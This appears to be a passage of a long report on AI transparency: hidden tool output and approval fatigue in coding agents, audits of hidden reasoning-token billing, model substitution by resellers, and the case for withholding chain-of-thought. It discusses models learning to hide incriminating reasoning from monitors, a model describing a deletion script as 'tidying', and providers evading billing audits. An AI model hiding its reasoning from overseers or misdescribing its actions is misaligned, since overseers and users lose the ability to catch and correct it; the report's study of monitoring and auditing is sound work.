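According to bcherny, Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month before its release, and most users preferred it, although it "missed the mark for a subset". He gave no figures. Anthropic's engineers may be unusually good at noticing when their own tool has gone wrong, and the objectors, who chose to post on a programmers' forum, may not be typical either. Still, their complaint is convincing however many users share it, because they explained how they used the names and why a number could not replace them.

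An unofficial modification called *Show File in Collapsed Read* suggests that the trade-off was smaller than argued. It keeps the short line but adds the file names, as in "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". For more than three files, it shows one name and a count of the rest. According to its description, Claude Code already displayed the names while reading, then dropped them when the line collapsed.

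### ChatGPT's "View analysis" button

By default, ChatGPT hides the code it uses to analyze data. When someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks a question about it, ChatGPT writes and runs a Python program to answer. OpenAI's *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT*, from the launch of GPT-4o, presents this as helpful to beginners. According to a Coursera guide that describes the feature as of March 2026, users click a "View analysis" button at the end of the response to see the code.

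The code can contain choices that affect the answer, but many users could not read it, so displaying it would only add clutter for them. Suppose a shop owner asks for last year's total sales, and 40 rows of her spreadsheet have no date. The program might skip those rows and give her a total that is too low. She could open the code and still not recognize the instruction that skipped them. A sentence beside the total, "I left out 40 sales with no date," would give her the information she needs.

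OpenAI advises users of the feature to review the generated code or output tables carefully and to verify critical results. The advice is sound but hard for beginners to follow, and it is easy to forget when the code is collapsed. TestingCatalog's *How to Enable 'Always Expand Code Output' in ChatGPT*, an undated guide, describes a setting that keeps the code open. People who regularly check the code can use it to avoid the extra click, if they know it exists.

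### Little direct evidence on what people open

No published study seems to have counted how often people open folded code or tool output in an AI product. Anthropic said most people don't look at Claude Code's reasoning, and Google said much the same about its consumer app, but neither gave a number.

Developers' own reports point the other way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of 115 surveyed software practitioners said they checked an agent's reasoning trace, logs or record of steps, and 73.9% said they reviewed its changes by hand. Both accounts can be true, because someone who checks a log once a week would probably say yes in a survey and still leave most logs unopened. People also tend to overstate their own diligence. Only usage records could show how often developers check.

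The evidence on default settings is also indirect. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, only 27% usually kept their tool's default model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule by June 2026 to let some commands run without asking. So heavy users of these tools do change defaults.

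Users who changed the default model or approval settings had an obvious reason to do so. A poor choice of model costs money or gives bad answers, and approval requests keep interrupting them. A folded block causes no such annoyance. If it contains something important, the user may not find out until much later, and may never realize that a display setting hid it. People probably change folding defaults less often, particularly if they aren't programmers, but nobody appears to have measured this.

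### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users grant 97% of approval requests. This alone doesn't prove that they approve without reading, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

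The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, so independent replication would be valuable. Even so, people in ordinary work would have to be several times more alert than the testers before approval requests became a dependable safeguard.

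People describe their own habits more favorably, but their answers still show a problem. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

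Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, told Willison that when she used the first version, with a much less reliable model, she read every request "extremely carefully" and often refused. When requests are nearly always fine, people presumably learn to stop checking them.

Even among developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). Heavy use of agents might explain both the awareness and the approvals, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people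 had used agents.

A user who reads an approval request may still not learn what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. These requests showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some commands were long and hard to interpret, and others were very short, such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often such requests lead to harm.

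The shop owner's script would cause this problem. If she saved it as "tidy.sh" and an agent asked to run `bash tidy.sh`, the request would fit on the screen, and she could read all of it and still not know about line 140. Displaying the whole command therefore isn't enough, though cutting a long command short is worse because the deletion may come at the end.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and it arrives when the user is already deciding what should happen next. The comparison with commands is imperfect because users also reject plans when they prefer a different approach, but it suggests that users will push back when a request describes the work in terms they care about.

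Many users are now asked to approve fewer actions. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check allows or blocks each action. In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on these plans. With fewer approval requests, users lose a chance to learn what the agent is about to do, so its written messages become more important.

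### Where a model should put a warning

A model usually does not know how an app will display its text. The same script might be fully visible in one app and collapsed in another. In Claude Code, the display has varied with the program version and the user's settings. A developer can describe the display in the system prompt, but the description will be wrong for any user who has switched on a setting such as focus mode.

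The safest assumption is that the reader will see only the plain text of the final message. A warning belongs in that text, near the top and before any code. A reader may never see a warning in a code comment, a reasoning summary or a tool's output. Progress updates are risky too, because an app may collapse them once the work is finished.

A warning in the final message comes too late if an agent has already taken an irreversible step. The agent should stop before deleting the backups and ask in words that make sense without the code, such as "May I permanently delete 62 backups from before September?" Its final message should then report the deletion, since the person may have forgotten the exchange or approved the request without reading it.

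The assistant should also state its assumptions in the reply when a wrong one would change the result. For example, it may have assumed that the shop owner keeps a second copy of her backups. If it mentions this only in its reasoning, she has no chance to correct it. She can read "I assumed that you have another copy of these files" in a few seconds.

If a model warned about everything, people would soon learn to skip its warnings, as they do with constant approval requests. It does not need to mention that a script creates a folder. It should warn only about things that could change what a sensible person does next. Each warning should name the files, money or people affected, because "Review this code before running it" gives the shop owner nothing specific to look for.

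### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the script example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open risky content by default | Shows her the lines around the deletion | The app has to recognize the risk |
| One-line statement of effects | Tells her that the script deletes backups | The statement may be wrong |
| Remembered preference | Keeps code open if she once chose that | Does nothing for people who never find the setting |
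| Complete log | Lets her find out which files went | Comes too late to save them |

Opening risky content would work best if the app displayed only the dangerous lines. Unfolding all 200 would give the shop owner more to scroll past. There is some evidence that a focused view helps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which display only changed lines, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Those developers may already have been more careful, so this doesn't prove that the diffs helped. An automated check like the one in auto mode could choose which lines to display, though it would miss some.

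A one-line statement of effects is easy to provide and reaches users who never expand hidden details. Its accuracy depends on its source. The model that wrote the deletion script also wrote the description "This script tidies your folder," which left out the deletion. A statement is more dependable when ordinary software produces it from what happened, as with a list of the files Claude read. The app can't always work out what a script will do before it runs, but it could first run the script on a copy of the folder and report, "62 files would be deleted."

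A remembered preference is safe when it only affects the display. If the shop owner chooses to keep all code open, the worst result is clutter. Remembered permission is riskier, because people give it to stop interruptions and it then applies to cases they never considered. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed approval requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue.

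Writing the rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studied people without professional software backgrounds who set standing rules in plain language for a simulated agent. Salerno and colleagues report that, for 113 participants, these rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. Participants chose "ask me" for most rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

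Of these remedies, only a complete log preserves details nobody thought important at the time. The log has to be complete and easy to search, which a folded display may not be. In the Claude Code discussion, one user found that the shortcut for more detail opened only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest required a second shortcut. Few people keep separate records; only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

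The one-line statement would help the shop owner most, because it works even if she never clicks anything or changes a setting. If the assistant also moved the old backups to a separate folder for a month before deleting them, she could still recover them if she missed the warning.

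## Checking bills and models when the work is invisible

In the sample response from OpenAI's guide, hidden reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 billed output tokens, or 86%. The customer could check the count for the visible text with a token counter, but would have to rely on OpenAI's count for the hidden reasoning.

A cap on output tokens can also leave the customer paying for no answer. A sample program in the guide sets the cap at 300. If the model needed 1,024 tokens of reasoning before it could answer, it would stop after 300, and OpenAI would return a response marked "incomplete" with no text. The customer would still pay for the question and the 300 tokens. A higher cap makes this less likely but raises the most that one request can cost.

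### How a provider could overcharge

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a provider can inflate a bill for hidden reasoning. In naive inflation, the provider reports more tokens than the model generated. In adaptive inflation, it pads the reasoning with cheap, useless text and charges for that too. If a lease question took 1,024 reasoning tokens, the provider could report 2,048, or add 1,024 tokens of filler and report 2,048 accurately. Counting the tokens would expose the false report but not the filler.

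In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, the same research group (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini produced about 25 reasoning tokens for every answer token, o1 about 39 and o3-mini about 46. At 25 to 1, customers cannot see about 96% of the output and have to take it on trust, though these ratios do not show whether anyone was overcharged. The ratio in OpenAI's sample response is only about 6 to 1, so the hidden share varies a lot with the model and the task.

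The sums involved in a single question are usually small, but they can be large for heavy use. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark run of o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. It estimates that misreporting the run's hidden tokens by 30% could have cost the customer more than $12,000.

Services that use several AI agents for one task have more ways to overcharge. Sun and colleagues point out that such a service could bill for unnecessary calls between agents, or for calls that never happened. It could also charge for a live web search but use stored results.

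### CoIn: checking a count without reading the text

CoIn is a system that lets an outside auditor check the hidden tokens without seeing the full reasoning. The provider has to commit to the tokens before anyone asks about them:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. With blocks of 256 tokens, the 1,024 tokens in OpenAI's example would make four.
2. Using a model that the auditor has chosen, the provider turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A token's embedding joined to its block's embedding is its fingerprint.
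3. The provider puts each fingerprint through a hash function, which produces a short code. Even a tiny change to the fingerprint would produce a different code.
4. The provider joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one code, called the root, is left. For 1,024 tokens this takes ten rounds. The provider sends the root to the auditor.
5. If the customer disputes the bill, they choose some of the blocks, 30% by default. The auditor asks for the fingerprints of about a tenth of the tokens in each, along with the other codes needed to recalculate the root.

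If the recalculated root matches the original, those fingerprints were in the tree from the start. So the provider can't invent a fingerprint after someone asks for it, which makes a false count hard to defend.

The auditor next looks for padding with two small neural networks. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how relevant the block is to the answer. If the scores are high enough, the provider passes the audit. Otherwise the auditor tries another block, and flags the provider only if no block passes. The customer can then ask to see the original reasoning.

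CoIn's best reported detection rate, 94.7%, applies when the provider adds three fake tokens for every genuine one. In OpenAI's example, that would mean billing for 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of 1,024. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, CoIn detected the padding 40.1% of the time.

Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less reason to cheat at such low rates. But an extra 10% on every request could be worth a lot to a large provider, and CoIn would miss it more than half the time. Auditing many responses would improve the odds of catching it but also produce more false alarms.

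Genuine reasoning can look like padding. The network that compares blocks with answers accepted about 88% of genuine samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks accepted about 83%. These rates don't apply to whole audits, which give an honest provider several chances to pass. Some mistakes may be unavoidable, because a model can spend a long time on an idea that it later drops. If Claude considers whether the shop owner could sublet, then finds that the lease forbids it, those tokens have little to do with its final answer about notice.

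CoIn works only if the provider builds the tree, answers the auditor's requests and reveals some information about the hidden reasoning. In a test on 100 mathematics samples, a language model used the exposed tokens and embeddings to write text that was similar in meaning to the original but worded very differently. A provider worried about distillation might still object to revealing that much.

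### Estimating the reasoning from the answer

In predictive auditing, which doesn't need the hash tree, an auditor trains a small language model to estimate, from a question and its answer, how many reasoning tokens came between them. The auditor flags the provider's count if it is far from the estimate.

The training needs examples that include the reasoning, so the provider has to release some. For their system, PALACE, Wang and colleagues used public collections of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model. The table shows PALACE's results with one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

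| Type of question | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Coding | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medical | 60% | 34% | 17% |

These errors are too large for checking a single bill. If the true count for a mathematics question were 1,024, an estimate with the average error would be about 650 or 1,390, so an auditor could not use it to detect a 20% overcharge.

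Totals are more useful because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A provider that added 30% to every mathematics question would probably stand out over thousands of requests. But the accuracy of the totals depends on the auditing model. With LLaMA3.2-1B, an even smaller model, the error in the medical total was 56%.

The number of hidden reasoning tokens is hard to predict, mainly because the same answer can follow very different amounts of reasoning. A model might reply "You can leave in March" after 300 reasoning tokens or 3,000, especially if the developer has changed the effort setting. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, simple neural networks that used only the lengths of the question and answer came within 25% of the true count less than a third of the time.

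### When the provider controls the evidence

Both methods are much less effective if the provider knows how the audit works and tries to beat it. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated dishonest providers against three auditing systems. The providers inflated the token count by up to 1,469% on average without detection by CoIn, which would turn an honest $100 reasoning bill into one for about $1,569. Against predictive auditing, they raised the auditor's estimates by 247% on average when the auditor had trained on data the provider had manipulated.

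The third system audits providers that show the full reasoning text. The same text can have more than one token count. For example, a provider could bill "lease" as one token or as two, "le" and "ase". A customer therefore cannot check a bill just by counting tokens, so the system checks whether the reported counts are plausible over many requests. Hoque and colleagues still overstated the total by 51% without setting off its alarm, so publishing the raw reasoning would not fully solve the billing problem.

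Auditors can make cheating harder by choosing the relevance test only after the provider has committed to its tokens. At most 28% of fabricated blocks passed when they did this, compared with 73% when the provider knew the test in advance. But testing whether text is relevant still can't establish that the model wrote it while answering the question.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that honest billing needs evidence the provider does not control. One option is secure hardware that counts the tokens and signs a receipt. For hidden reasoning, the receipt would also have to show that the model generated those tokens for that request; otherwise the provider could feed padding into the counter. Other options are a cryptographic proof of the calculation, or a trusted outside party that runs the request again. Hoque and colleagues built none of these, and the cost of using them at scale is still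 an open problem.

| Method | What it needs from the provider | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | A hash tree for each response, and fingerprints on request | That the model generated the text while answering |
| Predictive auditing | Sample questions, reasoning and answers | The exact count for one request |
| Statistical audit of visible reasoning | The full text and reported counts | That each count is correct |
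| Hardware that only counts tokens | Secure hardware and signed receipts | That hidden reasoning contains no padding |

### Incentives to produce more tokens

A provider can also raise a bill by making the model write more, without a false count or fake text. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this on four downloadable models. All five made the answers at least ten times longer on average, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. One method was a hidden instruction to explain more, and GPT-5.6 rated 97% of a sample of the resulting answers as natural.

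The test questions were multiple-choice, so the normal answers were probably short and easy to lengthen. A tenfold increase would be much harder to hide in a 20-page report. But if a provider lengthened the hidden reasoning, the customer would notice only a higher token count and perhaps a longer wait.

A provider's intentions are hard to judge. It might add the instruction "consider every possibility" to improve the answers. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that increases billable output as inflation, even if the provider says the change is meant to improve quality. Their definition therefore includes some practices that customers might welcome if they knew about them.

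Per-token pricing rewards providers for longer output, but they have to pay for the computing power to generate it, and customers can leave if another service gives them equally good answers for less. Overstating the token count is more tempting because it costs almost nothing. With a flat monthly subscription, providers instead save money by limiting reasoning or using a cheaper model.

Chen and colleagues also designed an audit that customers can run without the provider's help. The customer sends each question twice, the second time with a request for a longer answer. The second answer should be much longer, but if a hidden instruction has already lengthened the first, the extra request should add little. In tests on the four downloadable models, the audit detected an average of 85.1% of inflated services, with false alarms below 2%.

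They then tried it on 15 third-party services selling access to GPT models, and it flagged seven. They do not consider this proof that any service deliberately inflated its output, because they could not see how the services worked.

The individual results give further reasons for caution. A score of 3 was enough to flag a service, and six of the seven flagged services scored exactly 3, while the other scored 4. All seven were selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while all four services selling the older GPT-4o-mini scored zero. The newer models may respond differently to a request for more detail, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one service selling GPT-5.4-mini passed and four others did not. Running the same audit on OpenAI's own API would help settle the question.

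### Testing which model answered

A bill can have the right number of tokens and still charge for the wrong model. A service could advertise an expensive model, send requests to a cheap one and keep the difference. Unlike with the routing that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT, the customer gets no notice that the model may change.

Asking the model for its name is a poor test because the service can dictate the answer, so researchers look for characteristic behavior instead. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, studied ten gateways, services that sell access to several companies' models through one account. They asked difficult questions in mathematics, science and geography, as well as questions about recent events, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. They also held 25-turn conversations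 to test whether the model remembered a preference after the user changed it.

Some gateways had switched models without saying so, and some had charged prices that differed from those they advertised. Lin and colleagues checked the charges with this formula:

*Expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price*

Cached tokens are input that the service has recently processed and may charge less for. Any customer can recalculate a bill to catch a wrong price or a missing discount. But the provider supplies the output count for hidden reasoning, and the calculation can't show whether that count is right. Chen and colleagues cite differences of up to 62.8% between expected and actual charges at gateways, but don't say how many were overcharges.

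*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated unofficial API resellers, many of them used by people in countries where the official APIs are unavailable. The study found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 model offerings from three. Eleven of the 24 failed a check that identifies models by their style of answering. On a set of medical questions, Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right, while the resellers' versions got about 37%.

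A gap that large is serious for anyone relying on the answers, whatever caused it. Zhang and colleagues claim evidence of substitution only where the answers matched a specific other model, because a faulty service can also give bad answers and identifying a model by its style is probabilistic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites one such match from resellers of this kind, in which a model sold as GPT-5 looked like the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

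A service is harder to catch if it substitutes a cheap model for only some requests. Three methods from 2026 address this:

- *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* asks for random output, which differs in recognizable ways between models, and estimates how often a known substitute answered.
- *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. Two models may write alike but differ in which obscure facts they know. The researchers evaluated it on 16 commercial offerings.
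- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the advertised model. An honest service may have changed a setting, such as how random the output is, but that tends to shift all the answers. Occasional substitution produces a few strange ones among many normal ones.

These tests need genuine answers from the advertised model for comparison. When the suspect is a reseller, the tester can get them from the model's maker. If OpenAI itself began serving a weaker model under the same name, its own API could no longer supply a trustworthy comparison. A customer might detect the change by comparing new answers with ones saved earlier, but a legitimate settings change or model update could also explain the difference.

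### Has anyone actually been overcharged?

There is good evidence that some resellers have sold one model as another or charged prices different from those they published. The evidence that services deliberately lengthen answers is much weaker, because it consists mostly of borderline scores from one audit.

No one appears to have published evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has overstated its reasoning tokens. The studies of CoIn and predictive auditing simulated dishonest providers and did not examine any company's bills. They show that a provider could overcharge without customers easily noticing, which is a reason to want better checks.

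Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning that was usually about as long as the provider's count implied, which is the closest thing to an outside check of the counts. This is only mildly reassuring, because they used the matching length as part of the evidence that they had recovered the reasoning correctly.

The lack of evidence that large providers overbill is not very informative, because customers can't see the text they would need to check. Systematic overbilling would probably involve several employees and leave internal records, so people might eventually discover it another way. Whether outside auditors can demand those records depends on the law.

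In the meantime, the legal software firm could send the same 50 lease questions every month at the same effort setting and record the average number of reasoning tokens reported. If the average rose from 1,000 to 1,500 without any announced change, the firm could ask the provider why. This test would not show whether the count had been too high from the beginning, or whether an increase came from more reasoning or from overcounting.

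The firm could also compare providers by price per correct answer, checking the answers against the leases and taking the total from the bill. If another provider answers the same 50 questions equally well for half the price, the firm can switch without knowing whether either provider's token count is accurate.

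## The arguments for withholding reasoning and the replies to them

Providers give three main reasons for withholding raw reasoning. Rivals could train their own models on it, providers would face pressure to make it look good if users could see it, and it may contain text that users shouldn't see. All three reasons date from OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024.

### OpenAI's original statement

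OpenAI gave the most detail about its wish to monitor the model. Its argument had three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model's reasoning is readable and faithful, the company can search it for misconduct, such as signs that the model is manipulating the user.
2. This works only if the model can write freely, so the company must not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users.
3. Reasoning without that training may contain text that the company doesn't want users to see.
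4. The company should therefore keep the raw reasoning from users.

The first premise asks for more than monitoring needs, since reasoning that is only partly faithful can still reveal a bad plan.

In the same announcement, OpenAI says it taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, which it calls integrating its policies into the chain of thought. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise. Both could be true if OpenAI taught the model to think about the rules but never penalized it for writing thoughts that broke them. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI separated the two.

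OpenAI also cited "competitive advantage" without explaining it. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train models on the reasoning OpenAI had invested in. Providers now make that argument openly.

### Copying by rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that distillation justifies protecting the reasoning:

1. Rivals are collecting the outputs of leading models on a large scale to train their own.
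2. Raw reasoning helps them more than answers and summaries do.
3. Hiding the reasoning keeps it from them.
4. A rival's copy takes advantage of the original company's investment and may lack its safeguards.
5. Providers should therefore withhold raw reasoning.

There is considerable evidence of organized copying, although most of it comes from the companies that say they are its victims. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn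 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Most of the traffic Anthropic reported was not aimed mainly at reasoning text. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, which Anthropic says targeted coding and tool use. DeepSeek, which did seek written reasoning, made just over 150,000. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning only in a later phase of its campaign.

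OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) describes a campaign that focused on hidden reasoning. More than 4,000 users sent about 16,000 suspicious requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it did not report how many requests succeeded. In July, Moonshot had denied using distillation to make its Kimi K3 model.

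It is also unclear how much rivals gain. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that public information did not show how important distillation was, and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers could keep up. The agencies wrote five months later and may have had non-public evidence.

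#### How much the reasoning helps an imitator

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as richer training material than questions and answers alone. With access to the reasoning, an imitator can train a model on the steps as well as the result.

A provider gains less by hiding its model's reasoning if the model's answers already explain a lot. When Claude answers a question about a lease, it normally explains the answer, and an imitator can learn from the explanation.

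OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, compares the training value of raw reasoning with that of what customers can normally see. The company says it trained copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the exact reasoning, while the other received the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions.

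Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that after the first stage of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on summaries. OpenAI then trained both students with reinforcement learning. After that, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained on the exact reasoning led only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less.

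OpenAI still concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of cyberattack skills. Its results support the weaker claim that raw reasoning gives an imitator an advantage in some conditions. They also don't show how much the summaries helped, because neither student model was trained on answers alone.

#### Whether hiding it works

In 2026, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning that the major providers had encrypted, though the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. OpenAI has since reported that, in its own tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

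If those figures hold up outside OpenAI, taking the hidden reasoning directly has become much harder. But an imitator may not need it. *TraceForge* (2026) describes ways to generate new reasoning for training from questions, a model's answers and sometimes its summaries. The new reasoning doesn't have to match the original to be useful. Imitators have also bought logs of other people's conversations with AI models, and hiding the reasoning doesn't protect the answers in those logs.

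OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese actors had "moved beyond" extracting reasoning to more complex methods, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. But the campaign OpenAI found that July suggests that at least some of them still wanted the hidden reasoning.

#### Who bears the cost

Many people accuse the same US companies of training on other people's work without permission. That accusation is a reasonable reply to the companies' complaint that copying is unfair, but it doesn't address their claim about safety. A copied model without safeguards could help an attacker whether or not its makers had a right to the training data.

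A stronger objection is that countermeasures may also affect honest customers. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that people also use each method it describes for harmless purposes. Toner expects many countermeasures to flag some legitimate use by mistake.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies suggest limiting how deeply a model reasons when responding to suspected distillers. The agencies also say providers can switch these users to less capable models without telling them.

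Suppose the legal software firm sends the same 50 lease questions every month to check its bills. Repetitive, narrowly focused requests are one sign of distillation, although distillers usually send far more of them. If the provider flagged the firm by mistake, the answers it received could get worse without warning, and it would have no reasoning text to help it find out why.

### Pressure to make visible reasoning look good

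The Social Science Research Council sets out a second version of OpenAI's monitoring argument more clearly than OpenAI did. Companies can catch a model's misconduct by reading its reasoning. If they train the model to produce reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep misbehaving. Companies will be tempted to train it this way once the public can see the reasoning, so they should keep the reasoning hidden.

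The premise that reading a model's reasoning helps people monitor it has good support. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

But the same premise supports giving customers access to the reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (Andrew O'Shei, 2026) argues that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that hiding it lets a bad process run for longer. A provider's monitor might detect a cyberattack, but it probably wouldn't flag the legal software firm's assistant for contacting a landlord, which the firm never wants it to do.

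#### The accidental grading of reasoning

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally included reasoning in some of its training rewards. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used language models as graders to read the record of each attempt at a task and score it. Some of these graders could also read the reasoning of the model being trained, so that model might have learned to write reasoning that earned higher scores. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the disclosure.

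For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the mistake after building a system that scans training runs for it. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. This training, applied in various amounts, did not change particular features of the text, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the mistake had in any released model.

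Redwood mostly agreed, and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. It was still concerned about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader read, and the grader lowered the score only in those attempts. The grader would penalize just 15 of every million attempts overall, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability could stay the same. Redwood roughly estimated a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

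OpenAI's experiments tested other features of the reasoning, which may change at a different rate. The effect also depends on the total amount of training, because 15 in a million could be many attempts. OpenAI knows the total but treats it as commercially sensitive.

The experiments therefore reduce the worry about small accidents, but they don't show that a company could safely reward good-looking reasoning throughout training, which is the practice the argument is against.

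#### Hiding reasoning from users or from graders

OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding raw reasoning from customers when they released these models, but this didn't stop their graders from reading it. OpenAI's automatic scan is a more direct protection because it checks what can affect the model's rewards.

Showing reasoning could still create pressure indirectly. An embarrassing passage might spread online and lead managers to demand that the model stop writing such things. If people rate answers after reading the reasoning, and the company trains on those ratings, it may also end up rewarding reasoning that people like. The company could avoid this by using ratings only from people who didn't see the reasoning.

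Keeping reasoning away from graders doesn't fully solve the problem either. Redwood points out that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. A new model can also pick up bad habits from text written by an earlier one. Both can happen whether or not users see the reasoning.

The evidence supports keeping reasoning out of training rewards. It supports hiding reasoning from users only if companies would otherwise give in to pressure to train it to look better. Nobody appears to have tested whether they would.

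### Harmful, private and confusing text

OpenAI said in 2024 that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, and it gives similar advice to developers who use gpt-oss. The argument is that raw reasoning sometimes contains text that could do harm if a user read it. The table lists the main kinds of such text and the reply to each.

| What the reasoning may contain | Why a company might withhold it | Reply |
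|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | The model may work out harmful details that it leaves out of the answer | The company can remove the dangerous passage and show the rest |
| Private information | The reader may not be the person it concerns | This matters less if the reader supplied the information |
| A developer's confidential instructions | Users could learn what the developer told the model | The developer wrote the instructions, so they are no reason to hide the text from the developer |
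| Confusing or abandoned ideas | A reader could mistake a rejected idea for advice | The app can label the text and keep it separate from the answer |

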